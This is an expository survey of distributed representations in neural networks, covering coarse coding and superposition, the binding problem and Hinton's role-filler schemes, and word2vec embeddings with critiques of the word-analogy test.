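The formula for false positives covers one word at a time. Two years later, in *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988) calculated how many symbols a group of units can hold at once. In the memories they studied, each symbol has an arbitrary pattern of units. Storing a symbol turns on all the units in its pattern, and a symbol counts as present if all its units are on. As more symbols are stored, their patterns may together turn on all the units of a symbol that was never stored. Rosenfeld and Touretzky called such a symbol a ghost, and there is no general way to tell it from a stored one by inspecting the memory.

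They found that, if each symbol has a random pattern of the best fixed size, n units can hold any s symbols from an alphabet of about

0.0086 × e^(0.468 n/s)

symbols, with a 1% chance that a ghost appears. For example, 200 units can hold any 5 symbols from an alphabet of about a million. The size of the alphabet grows exponentially with the number of units, but for a fixed alphabet, doubling the number of symbols stored together takes twice as many units.

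### Superposition in modern networks

Language models may save units in a similar way. A text can have any of a vast number of properties, such as being in French or mentioning a dog, but each text has only a few. Interpretability researchers call these properties features, and they call it "superposition" when a layer represents more features than it has units. According to a hypothesis discussed in a later section, each feature has its own direction, a vector over the layer's units, and the hidden state is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) assumes far fewer active features than units, and far fewer units than possible features, which are the conditions Rosenfeld and Touretzky's memories were designed for.

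*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with two features that share one unit. The unit's activation is 1 if only feature A is present, −1 if only feature B is present, and 0 if neither is. One unit in the next layer detects A by responding only to positive values, and another detects B by responding only to negative values. They fail only when both features are present, because 1 and −1 cancel. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, the expected squared error for the two together is 0.0002. Reserving the unit for A and always treating B as absent gives an error of 0.01, fifty times as large.

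The scheme depends on detectors that ignore values of the wrong sign. A purely linear detector, which only multiplies the activation by a weight and adds a constant, can never account for more than half the variance in either feature, however rare the features are. Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The next layer can recover any one of them exactly if it is active alone, but if all three are equally active, their vectors add to zero and the units have the same activations as when no feature is present.

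*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the idea of superposition to earlier work on word embeddings and compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that small networks can learn superposition when trained to compress artificial features through a narrow layer and reconstruct them. The networks represented some features in their own dimensions, represented others in shared dimensions, and left out the rest, in proportions that depended on how sparse and how important the features were. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) varied the width of the same kind of network. Narrow networks left out some features even though all the features were statistically alike. As width increased, the number of features represented rose continuously until every feature had a direction.

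### How many features fit

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many units a layer needs. Suppose there are m possible features, at most s are present at once, and the next layer reads each feature with a dot product. When the layer reads one feature, every other feature present adds an error that depends on how much its direction overlaps the weights used for reading. If no feature has a strength above 1 and no overlap exceeds ε/s, the total error is at most ε.

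Two random directions over n units typically overlap by about 1/√n, so keeping a typical overlap within ε/s takes about (s/ε)² units. Keeping every pair among m directions within that limit multiplies this number by a factor proportional to log m. For a fixed error ε, a layer therefore needs a number of units proportional to s² log m.

The number of units needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of m, so the number of possible features can grow exponentially with the number of units. But doubling s, the number of features present at once, takes about four times as many units. Garg and colleagues proved that no arrangement of directions needs far fewer. A more elaborate decoder, which searches for a small set of features that would add up to the observed activations, needs a number of units that grows only in proportion to s, apart from a logarithmic factor. But a layer of ordinary units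 cannot do this search in one step, and giving each detector a bias and an activation function does not help much. Hinton and colleagues recognised a similar limit in 1986, warning that coarse coding is pointless if the network must unpack the code before using it.

These bounds hold for the worst possible combination of features, and a trained network may do better on the combinations it usually receives. Computing new features is also harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit on networks that compute many simple yes-or-no functions of their inputs. With certain limits on depth and parameter count, a network with n units per layer can compute at most about n²/log n such functions, although it could store exponentially many answers. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) notes that Adler and Shavit also got close to n² by applying a threshold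 after each stage.

### Evidence from trained language models

It is less clear how far large language models rely on superposition. In November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described superposition in these models as a hypothesis.

Individual units in language models often respond to several unrelated features, but this does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features may have directions at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the axes of the two units that carry them. Each unit then responds to both features, although there are no more features than units and the features do not interfere with each other. Training can also produce mixed units even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own.

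Researchers therefore try to recover the features themselves, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state by adding a few directions from a large dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the results to estimate how many units a layer would need to carry its features without interference, and infers superposition if the layer has fewer. The estimate is less accurate if the dictionary doesn't match the layer's features.

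Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) tested the dictionaries in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. If hidden states are sums of a fixed set of features, a small dictionary should contain the most common features, and larger dictionaries should keep those and add rarer ones. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on two large models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 directions also appeared in the dictionaries of all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for a standard method that does not require sparsity.

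Shi and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score on these tests therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses. The agreement that Peng and colleagues found is stronger evidence, because separately chosen random directions would rarely match. But to show that the model uses the shared features, researchers would still have to change a feature and observe the predicted change in the model's behaviour.

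The way models improve with size also provides indirect evidence. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the error of small networks with strong superposition fell roughly in inverse proportion to their width. Shi and colleagues report that language models follow a similar trend, but nobody has established that superposition is the cause. Some concepts in language models lie along curves or take up several dimensions, so counting single directions would not fully describe what a layer stores.

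## The binding problem and Hinton's pairing of parts with roles

A network can represent a dot's position with few units by using one group for its horizontal coordinate, x, and another for its vertical coordinate, y. With 100 units in each group, 200 units can specify 10,000 positions. The scheme fails when there are two dots. Dots at (2, 5) and (7, 3) turn on the units for x = 2, x = 7, y = 3 and y = 5, but so do dots at (2, 3) and (7, 5). In their 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem, because the representation does not specify which x goes with which y.

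The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of dots. If all the coordinates differ, three dots allow 6 possible pairings and five allow 120. The same problem affects any features represented by separate groups of units. In the example from Hinton's lecture, a yellow triangle and a blue circle activate the same colour and shape units as a blue triangle and a yellow circle.

A conventional program solves the problem by creating a record for each dot and storing its two coordinates in neighbouring memory locations. Hinton points out that vision can use space in a similar way. Surfaces are generally opaque, so only one thing is visible at each place in the visual field. If the brain has one map for colour and another for shape, it can assume that properties at the same place on both maps belong to the same thing. This method does not work for a relation such as loving, because location cannot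 show who loves whom.

### A language with two words

The binding problem can arise even when only one item is present. Suppose a unit should respond to a dot at (x₁, y₁) or (x₂, y₂), but not at (x₁, y₂) or (x₂, y₁). Each of the four coordinates occurs in one position where the unit should respond and one where it should not, so no coordinate by itself determines whether the unit should respond.

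Hinton and colleagues illustrate this with a "microlanguage" of three-letter strings. Each string starts with w or l, continues with i or e, and ends with g or r. Of the eight possible strings, only wig and leg are words. A decision unit must turn on only for these two.

Suppose each letter has its own unit, connected directly to the decision unit. Let W, L, I, E and G be the weights from the units for those letters, and let θ be the decision unit's threshold. The four strings that end in g require:

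- wig: W + I + G > θ
- leg: L + E + G > θ
- weg: W + E + G ≤ θ
- lig: L + I + G ≤ θ

Adding the conditions for wig and leg gives W + L + I + E + 2G > 2θ, but adding those for weg and lig gives W + L + I + E + 2G ≤ 2θ. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights satisfies all four conditions.

The letter units identify the string, since each of the eight strings produces a different pattern. But a weighted sum can only count each letter for or against the string being a word. Replacing the decision unit with a group of units that has one pattern for words and another for non-words would not help, because any unit that takes different values in the two patterns faces the same contradiction.

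Units for pairs of letters solve the problem. One unit turns on only when the string starts with wi, and another only when it starts with le. Suppose these two units and the unit for g each have a weight of 1 to the decision unit, whose threshold is 1.5. Then wig and leg each produce a total of 2, which turns the decision unit on, while every other string produces at most 1.

This is conjunctive coding, in which units respond to combinations of features. Such a code can be distributed rather than local. The wi unit is on for both wig and wir, and the g unit is on for four different strings, so the network needs no unit for any whole word.

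### The cost of conjunctive coding

The most direct form of conjunctive coding has one unit for every complete combination of property values. If objects have k properties with v possible values each, this takes v^k units, whereas using a separate group of units for each property takes k × v. With six properties of ten values each, that is a million units compared with 60.

Covering only pairs of properties takes far fewer units. Six properties form 15 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, so 1,500 units cover them all. But some tasks need units that respond to larger combinations. For example, a weighted sum of units that each depend on only one or two of three inputs cannot determine whether an odd number of the inputs are on. Hinton and colleagues thought it was generally hard to specify in advance how large the combinations must be, and preferred to look for learning procedures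 that would find suitable units.

Highly specific units also make generalisation harder, because nothing a network learns through a unit for red triangles transfers to red squares.

Some researchers therefore prefer to bind features by timing, an idea that Christoph von der Malsburg proposed in the early 1980s. *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (2025) uses the example that a lion is larger than a monkey. The neurons for "lion" fire in synchrony with those for the role "larger", and the neurons for "monkey" with those for "smaller", but the two pairs fire at different times. Reversing the relation changes only the timing, so the same neurons can represent the lion in either role.

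O'Reilly and Busby defended conjunctive coding against advocates of synchrony in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* (2001). They argued that the number of units becomes unmanageable only if each combination has its own unit. A coarse conjunctive unit responds to several combinations, and the pattern over many such units can show which combination is present.

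They illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six units represent the individual features, and one extra unit turns on for a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. Suppose a scene contains two objects that differ in both colour and shape. A red circle with a green square turns the extra unit on, but a red square with a green circle leaves it off. For every choice of two colours and two shapes, one pairing turns the unit on and the other does not. Seven units can therefore distinguish all 18 such scenes, whereas using one unit for each coloured shape would take nine.

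A single on-off unit can distinguish the possible pairings only when there are two objects. Three colours and three shapes can form three objects in six ways, which is too many for one such unit. O'Reilly and Busby expected a realistic network to have many overlapping conjunctive units, so that no single unit would need such a carefully chosen set of combinations.

### A network that learned spatial relations

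O'Reilly and Busby also tested whether a network could learn conjunctive units for itself. Their network received a four-by-four grid containing two different objects, arranged in the same row or the same column. Each grid location had eight feature units, and an object was a pattern with two of them on, which allows 28 objects. The network had to answer four kinds of question:

- given a location, which object is there
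- given an object, where it is
- given an object, where it is and how it is placed relative to the other object
- given a location, which object is there and how it is placed relative to the other object

The possible relations were left, right, above and below. The network had one group of units for objects and one for locations, and each could serve as input or output depending on the question. O'Reilly and Busby avoided separate groups for the object in question and the object it was compared with, because these would have solved much of the binding problem in advance. They also thought such a design became implausible as the number of roles and objects increased.

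The network trained on 26 of the 28 objects. These can form 62,400 displays, counting each arrangement twice because the question can be about either of its two objects. After training on 16,000 displays, the network was about 95% correct on familiar objects in new locations. After training on about a tenth of the displays, it was about 80% correct. It had only 200 hidden units. Many of these responded to partial combinations of object features, locations and relations. Others responded to a location regardless of the object, or to object features regardless of location.

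The network did almost as well with the two objects missing from its training, but its error rate on them levelled off at about 15%. Both objects were new pairs of familiar features, each of which had occurred in at least five training objects. The result shows that conjunctive units can support substantial generalisation, although the network did not learn a rule that works for every object.

The results also depended on the learning procedure. O'Reilly and Busby used Leabra, which supplements error correction with competition between units and a tendency to strengthen connections between units that are active together. It generalised about twice as well as a procedure without these additions. A version of backpropagation adapted to networks with two-way connections failed to learn the task.

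### Binding errors in current models

Models that process images still make binding errors. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, studied vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. In one task, the model must find a target such as a green T among green Ls and red Ts.

They first showed single coloured shapes to a model called Qwen2.5-VL and measured the similarity between its internal vectors. If the model used a separate code for each combination, a green T would be no more similar to a green L than to a red square. If it reused codes for colours and shapes, objects that shared one feature would have intermediate similarity. The observed similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from reused codes and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate codes. When the model searched for a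 target, its attention went mainly to the distractors that shared a feature with the target.

The reuse that lets a network recombine features thus also causes confusion when several objects are present, but it need not make binding impossible. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) concerns models such as CLIP, which convert pictures and captions into vectors separately and learn to match them. It shows that vectors with relatively few dimensions can record which features go together, and rules out a shortage of dimensions as the cause of the models' errors. The cause is that training rewards the models very little for recording the bindings. Training penalizes even a code with the bindings exactly reversed only slightly, which helps to explain why these models sometimes do worse than chance.

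### Why a whole is not the sum of its parts

A thought or a scene has parts that are themselves complex, and a network has to represent how they fit together. In the simplest scheme in the 1986 chapter, each role has its own group of units. The network represents the fact that chimpanzees like onions by putting the pattern for chimpanzees in the "agent" group and the pattern for onions in the "patient" group. Either group can hold the pattern for any item, so the items have distributed representations and only the roles are local. A third group represents the relationship, in this case liking, and controls how the agent and patient groups affect each other.

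This scheme binds each item to its role, but it leaves an item's representations in different roles unconnected. The network uses one set of units to represent chimpanzees when they like something and another set when something likes them, so the weights it learned for chimpanzees as agents have no effect when chimpanzees are patients.

A network could instead add the patterns for all the parts. If John's pattern is (1, 1, 0) and Mary's is (0, 1, 1), their sum is (1, 2, 1) whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John.

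Hinton and colleagues had another reason for rejecting plain sums. In their scheme, the pattern for an animal contains the pattern for its type, such as ape. If the pattern for a car contained the pattern for a wheel in the same way, the network would treat a car as a kind of wheel and give it the properties of wheels.

A whole and one of its parts also cannot both be active in the same group of units, because different items are alternative patterns over those units. The chapter's example is remembering John's father. The network has to represent John to know whose father to look for, but the pattern for the father would have to replace the pattern for John.

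### Combining each part with its role

The chapter's solution comes from Hinton's 1981 paper on semantic networks. It starts from the observation that each part of a whole plays a particular role in it. In a shape made of smaller shapes, each smaller shape has a size, an orientation and a position relative to the whole. In a proposition, each object has a role such as agent or patient. The chapter uses the word "identity" for the filler, the thing that occupies a role.

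The network first combines each filler with its role to produce a new pattern. It then adds these new patterns to represent the whole, possibly with some further features that belong to the whole and to none of its parts. For example, six units could represent the following combinations:

- John as lover: (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- Mary as lover: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)
- John as loved: (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0)
- Mary as loved: (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0)

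The two thoughts now have different sums:

- John loves Mary: (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0)
- Mary loves John: (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1)

The patterns for the combinations are quite different from the patterns for John and Mary on their own, and do not contain them. This removes the conflict with types, because the pattern for "John loves Mary" no longer contains the pattern for John, which would have marked the thought as a kind of John. It contains the pattern for John as lover, as does every thought in which John loves someone, and those thoughts do form a type. Hinton and colleagues give the example of men with wooden legs, a type defined by a particular kind of part in a particular role. The network can therefore represent wholes and parts with the same mechanism it uses for types and instances.

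The proposal needs a way to recover the fillers from the combined patterns. Hinton and colleagues sketch a network with one group of units for the filler in focus, one for the role in focus, and a separate group for each role in the structure. The pattern in the role-in-focus group determines which of the separate groups can interact with the filler group. The network retrieves the person John loves by setting the role in focus to "loved". The group for that role then drives the filler group into the ordinary pattern for Mary. To build a structure, the network reverses this process. It represents a filler and a role explicitly, and the group for that role takes on the combined pattern.

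Only one filler and one role can be explicit at a time, but the separate groups of units can hold several combinations at once. Because each role has its own units in this sketch, adding the combined patterns is the same as placing them side by side. The general proposal allows the patterns to overlap, as they do in the six-unit example.

The chapter gives no formula for combining a filler with a role. Paul Smolensky later supplied one, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) presents evidence that trained networks use codes of this general kind.

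### Reduced descriptions

One proposition can be part of another. In the lecture's example, "Jacques was annoyed that Tony helped George", the proposition "Tony helped George" fills a single role in the larger one. If the network has 1,000 units and reserves 250 for that role, a proposition that would occupy all 1,000 on its own has to fit into 250.

A conventional program avoids this difficulty by using pointers, since a memory address takes up the same space however large the record it refers to. Hinton and colleagues argue that combined filler-role patterns can serve the same purpose. Given the pattern for a whole and a role, the network can recover the full pattern for the part that fills that role. It can also turn a full pattern into a more compact one that fits into a larger structure. Repeating these two operations would allow structures within structures to any depth.

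Hinton (1988) developed this idea in *Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks* and called the compact pattern a reduced description. On his view, which emerged from conversations with the computer scientist Allen Newell, a symbol is a small representation of an object that gives access to a fuller one. A memory address meets this definition, but its digits usually carry no information about the object. A reduced description resembles its object in useful ways. For example, the compact pattern for "Tony helped George" might indicate that the proposition is about helping. The network could then do most of its processing with reduced descriptions, in parallel, and expand one only a few times per second.

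A reduced description cannot preserve every detail of an arbitrary full pattern, because 250 on-off units have far fewer possible states than 1,000 units do. If the network has already stored the full pattern, the reduced one needs only enough detail to retrieve it, as a content-addressable memory can retrieve an item from a partial clue. A newly composed thought is harder to handle, because the network has to store it before discarding the details.

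Hinton's 1988 paper explains how a network might move through a structure with several levels. He describes a room with a picture of another room on its wall. The network should apply the same knowledge to both rooms and be able to represent the depicted room in as much detail as the real one. He therefore proposed that all the main units represent whichever object is in focus, with reduced descriptions for its parts. When attention moves to the picture, its reduced description expands to fill the main units. The picture therefore has two entirely different patterns, one for when it is a part and one for when it is the whole in focus.

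Moving back up is more difficult, because the pattern for the picture has replaced the pattern for the room. The network has to reduce the picture again and then retrieve the room from a temporary memory. Hinton suggested storing recent patterns in a second set of weights on the same connections. These weights would change quickly and soon decay to zero, while the ordinary weights would hold long-term knowledge. He reported that in his unpublished simulations from 1973, such weights let a network interrupt a procedure, run the same procedure on a smaller problem, and then resume where it had stopped.

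### One structure at a time

The 1986 chapter describes the mechanism for combining fillers with roles as a sketch of what "might be necessary" and does not report a simulation of it. It also does not explain how a network would learn to reduce full patterns and expand them again. Hinton and colleagues said that one of the hard problems that remained was how distributed representations relate to the structured descriptions used in AI programs.

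A network with one group of units per role can also represent only one structure at a time. Several copies of the full set of groups would let it represent more, but each copy would need the same knowledge in its weights. Another chapter of the 1986 volumes describes connections that a network can reprogram as needed, so that the copies can share one store of knowledge, but even this becomes difficult with more than a few copies.

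Hinton and colleagues thought people might have the same limitation. People seem able to handle very few structures of the same general type at once, even though the brain has billions of cells working in parallel. This could be because most of those cells are used to represent one structure in rich detail. Each step in a sequence of symbolic thoughts would then be one state of a large network, with the parallel processing taking place within the step. In 1988, Hinton was tempted to identify each change of focus with a step in a "train of thought". He also suggested that practice makes a task automatic by producing better reduced descriptions, so that fewer changes of focus are needed. He was more cautious in his lecture, where he said that the binding problem might explain why consciousness is serial, but that it might not.

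Human vision offers some support for the idea. People who see several objects very briefly often combine the colour of one with the shape of another, and they avoid such errors by attending to the objects one at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that the same remedy works for vision-language models. They studied Molmo, a model trained to write the coordinates of each object in turn before answering. Its internal attention moved from object to object in step with the coordinates, although nobody had trained the attention directly. When the researchers replaced the attention for one object with that for another, the model became more likely to write the second object's coordinates. Training other models to write coordinates in this way eliminated binding errors and helped the models handle new combinations of features.

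The models in these experiments had to count objects or search for a target. They could do so by working through a list, without returning from a part to the larger structure that contains it.

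## Learned word vectors and the analogy test

In the examples so far, someone had to choose the patterns for chimpanzees, John and Mary by hand, and how sensibly a network generalised depended on that choice.

### A network that learned two family trees

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network that found its own patterns. He drew two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. They contain 104 facts, such as who Colin's aunts are, expressed through twelve relationships, including father, wife and niece.

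The network had 24 input units for people and 12 for relationships. Each question turned on one unit in each group, such as those for Colin and "aunt". Because each person had a separate unit, the input made no two people more alike than any other two, so any similarity between their internal patterns had to come from training. The person units fed a group of only six hidden units, and the relationship units fed another six. Two more hidden layers combined the results and activated the output units for the people who were correct answers.

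After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, the network answered all 100 correctly. Hinton then examined the weights leading into the six hidden units for people and found that some units encoded properties the input did not name. One unit mainly distinguished the English from the Italians. Most of the others did not depend on nationality, so each English person had a similar pattern to their Italian counterpart. Another unit encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and another encoded the branch of the family.

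No unit encoded the person's sex, probably because the relationship alone determines the sex of the answer. An aunt, for example, is female whether she is Colin's or Charlotte's. One of the six relationship units encoded the sex of the answer.

These properties are useful because each supports rules that cover many facts. For example, if the first person is old and the relationship is "husband", the answer is probably old too. Hinton called such a rule a micro-inference.

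He trained the network twice from different random weights, each time testing it on the four facts left out of training. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Simple correlations between people would not have helped, because the person in each test question had never occurred with the correct answer during training. But eight answers are very little evidence, and the people and relationships had all appeared in other training facts. The network had no link between Colin as the person asked about and Colin as an answer, because separate units represented the two roles.

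### From family facts to running text

In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues applied the same approach to ordinary text. Their network predicts the next word from several previous ones. Each previous word turns on one input unit from a set that has one for every word in the vocabulary, as *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes. The weights from that unit form the word's vector, now called its embedding. The network places the embeddings side by side, combines them in a hidden layer, and gives every word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

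All input positions share one table of weights, so a word has the same embedding whether it comes first or fifth. The combined vector still encodes word order because each position has its own place in it.

Such networks were slow to train. With 500 hidden units and a vocabulary of a million words, the output layer alone has 500 million weights. Shortcuts reduced the computation for the output layer, but the hidden layer still required a lot. Mikolov and colleagues at Google removed the hidden layer. They expected the simpler models to represent the data less precisely but to learn from far more text.

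"Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space" (Mikolov et al., 2013) proposed two models for learning word vectors, both released in the program word2vec. The continuous bag-of-words model (CBOW) averages the vectors of the surrounding words to predict the word in the middle. Skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the middle one.

### Training skip-gram

Skip-gram takes each word in a text in turn as the centre word and pairs it with every word up to c places away. When c = 2 and the centre word is "king" in "the young king ruled wisely", skip-gram pairs "king" with "the", "young", "ruled" and "wisely".

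Every word has two vectors, v for when it is the centre word and u for when it is a neighbour. In the basic model, the probability of finding word o near centre word i is:

p(o | i) = exp(u_o · v_i) / Σ_w exp(u_w · v_i)

The sum covers every word w in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors to raise the average logarithm of this probability over all pairs in the text. Computing the sum at each step is impractical because a vocabulary may contain 100,000 to 10 million words.

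Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced this calculation with an easier task called negative sampling. For each real pair, the program draws k random words, n₁ to n_k, and learns to distinguish the real neighbour from the random words. It tries to maximise:

log σ(u_o · v_i) + log σ(−u_n₁ · v_i) + … + log σ(−u_n_k · v_i)

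Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The first term increases with the dot product for the real pair, and the others increase as the dot products with the random words fall.

Suppose the centre vector for "king" is (1, 1), the neighbour vector for "ruled" is (1, −1), and one random word, "carrot", has the neighbour vector (−1, 1). Both dot products are 0, so the model gives each word a probability of 0.5 of being a real neighbour. Training moves "king" towards "ruled" and away from "carrot". It also moves "ruled" towards "king" and "carrot" away from it. After one step of size 0.1, "king" is (1.1, 0.9), "ruled" is (1.05, −0.95) and "carrot" is (−1.05, 0.95). The probability is now 0.57 for "ruled" and 0.43 for "carrot".

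If "queen" also often occurs near "ruled", training moves its centre vector towards the same neighbour vector. Words that occur in similar contexts therefore end up with similar embeddings, although the program never compares the words directly.

About 5 to 20 random words per pair worked well for small collections of text, and 2 to 5 were enough for large ones. Two further choices affect how much the model learns from common words. The program draws random words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power of 3/4, so a word 10,000 times as common as another is drawn only 1,000 times as often. It also skips many occurrences of very common words, since nearly every word occurs near "the". At a typical setting, it skips about 97% of the occurrences of a word that makes up 1% of the text.

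GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning introduced in 2014, first counts how often each pair of words occurs close together in the whole text collection. It then adjusts the word vectors until the dot product of each pair's vectors, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of the pair's count. Rare pairs have less influence.

### King − man + woman

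Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), at Microsoft Research, introduced the analogy test in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. They studied the word vectors of a recurrent network, a language model that carries information forward from one word to the next, and found that the difference between the vectors for "apple" and "apples" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "car" and "cars". They called such a difference an offset, and used offsets to answer questions of the form "a is to a* as b is to what?"

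For "man is to woman as king is to what?", the method scales the word vectors to length 1 and computes:

x = king − man + woman

It then finds the vocabulary word whose vector has the highest cosine with x. The answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected word, b*, here "queen".

Some made-up vectors show the ideal case (without the scaling, to keep the numbers simple):

- man: (1, 3, 0)
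- woman: (1, 3, 2)
- king: (4, 0, 0)
- queen: (4, 0, 2)

The offset from man to woman is (0, 0, 2). Adding it to king gives (4, 0, 2), the vector for queen. Learned vectors never match exactly, so the method picks the word whose vector is nearest to the result.

The Microsoft researchers wrote 8,000 questions about word forms, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" With their best vectors, 39.6% of the answers were correct, compared with 16.5% for the best vectors from an older statistical method and a small fraction of 1% for random guessing.

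Mikolov and colleagues at Google then built the larger test that became standard. It has 8,869 semantic questions of five types and 10,675 syntactic questions of nine types. They listed pairs of words by hand and combined the pairs into questions, so 68 American cities and their states produced about 2,500 questions. Capitals and American cities account for about 85% of the semantic questions. Only 506 questions, or under 3% of the test, concern male and female pairs like king and queen.

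They compared four kinds of model, using 640-dimensional vectors and the same 320 million words of text:

| Model | Semantic questions correct | Syntactic questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9% | 36% |
| Feedforward network | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

A skip-gram model with 1,000 dimensions, trained on 6 billion words, answered 65.6% of all the analogy questions correctly. Accuracy depends heavily on the amount of training text. In *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (2026), skip-gram models trained on the small Brown Corpus correctly answered 12% to 20% of the semantic questions they were given and under 1% of the syntactic ones.

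The test is still in use. *A New Pair of GloVes* (2025), for example, applied it to GloVe vectors trained on newer text.

### The excluded words

The high scores depend on excluding the three words in the question from the search, a rule that Mikolov and colleagues mentioned in parentheses. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested skip-gram vectors without this rule. The word nearest to the computed vector was the starting word (king, in king − man + woman) in 93% of cases and the added word (woman) in another 5%.

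Excluding "king" can produce a correct answer even when the offsets have nothing in common, although a person solving the analogy would also rule it out. In the made-up example, suppose queen were (4, 2, 0) instead. The offset from king to queen would be (0, 2, 0), at right angles to the offset from man to woman. The sum would still be (4, 0, 2), with a cosine of 0.89 with king and 0.80 with queen. With king excluded, the test picks queen because it is near king.

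To measure this effect, Linzen tried methods that ignore or reverse the offset. Choosing the nearest neighbour of b gave the right answer for 70% of the plurals, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it got 45% right. Much of the score on plurals therefore reflects how close words like "bananas" and "banana" already are. The full method beat these alternatives on every type of question, but by widely varying margins.

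Its accuracy also ranged from 13% to 90% across question types, with high scores for capitals and comparatives and low scores for currencies and adverbs. Reversing the questions lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points on average, and from 69% to 17% for American cities and states. If the offsets were consistent, reversal should make no difference, since the same offset would apply with its sign changed. But many cities share a state, and their offsets to it cannot be equal unless the cities have the same vector.

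A higher score on the analogy test does not necessarily mean that the offsets are more consistent. Linzen compared vectors trained with windows of two, five and ten words on each side. The two-word window had the lowest accuracy, 53%, compared with 60% and 58% for the others. But it beat the method of simply choosing the nearest neighbour of b by 42 points, compared with 36 and 33 for the others.

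Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found a similar dependence on nearness in the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), a harder test with 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. Accuracy fell as the correct answer got further from the words in the question. They also noticed that excluding the input words makes some questions impossible. For example, the answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is "white", which the rule forbids. Montalvão (2022), in *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests*, concluded that nearness contributes much more information than the analogy does when GloVe vectors are used to answer such questions.

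### What remains when the input words stay in

These results show that the standard test is a poor measure of consistent offsets, but not that the offsets are inconsistent. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated the two issues. They write o_a for the offset from a to a*, and o_b for the offset from b to b*. Apart from scaling, the similarity between x and the correct answer is then:

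(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

The first term measures how near b is to b*, and only the second compares the offsets. In real word2vec vectors, the first term was the largest and the second was almost always smaller, though positive.

The same algebra explains why the method usually returns b. For vectors of length 1 and offsets of equal length, x is closer to b* than to b only if the angle between the offsets is less than 60 degrees. For word2vec, the average cosine between offsets for relations such as singular and plural was 0.295, which corresponds to about 73 degrees.

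Offsets can also point in similar directions simply because country names occupy one region of the space and capitals another. In that case, even the offsets of mismatched pairs, such as France to Beijing and China to Paris, will point roughly the same way. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared the offsets of correctly matched pairs with those of shuffled pairs. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two randomly chosen matched offsets are more similar to each other than two randomly chosen shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score of 1 means that the matched offsets are always more similar.

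They applied this measure to BATS, along with the analogy test in its standard form and with the input words allowed as answers:

| Type of relation | Vectors | Standard accuracy | Accuracy with input words allowed | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (student, students) | word2vec | 69% | 10% | 0.85 |
| | GloVe | 65% | 22% | 0.86 |
| Derivation (mad, madness) | word2vec | 16% | 0.5% | 0.68 |
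| | GloVe | 17% | 2% | 0.71 |
| World knowledge (Athens, Greece) | word2vec | 20% | 20% | 0.56 |
| | GloVe | 28% | 12% | 0.62 |
| Word meaning (sofa, couch) | word2vec | 6% | 0.6% | 0.54 |
| | GloVe | 8% | 0.8% | 0.55 |

Most of the accuracy disappears when the input words are allowed as answers. The exception is word2vec on world-knowledge analogies, possibly because an input word is sometimes the right answer, as with snow and sugar, which are both white.

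Pairing consistency gives a more favourable result for inflection, where matched offsets are clearly more similar than shuffled ones. Derivation has lower accuracy than world knowledge on the standard test but higher pairing consistency. In word2vec, the average cosine between offsets for world knowledge was 0.198 for the real pairs and 0.170 for shuffled ones, so most of the similarity came from the positions of whole categories. Synonyms, opposites and similar relations show little sign of a consistent offset.

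Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, summarise the evidence as showing that offsets for the same relation are usually closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but more parallel than expected by chance.

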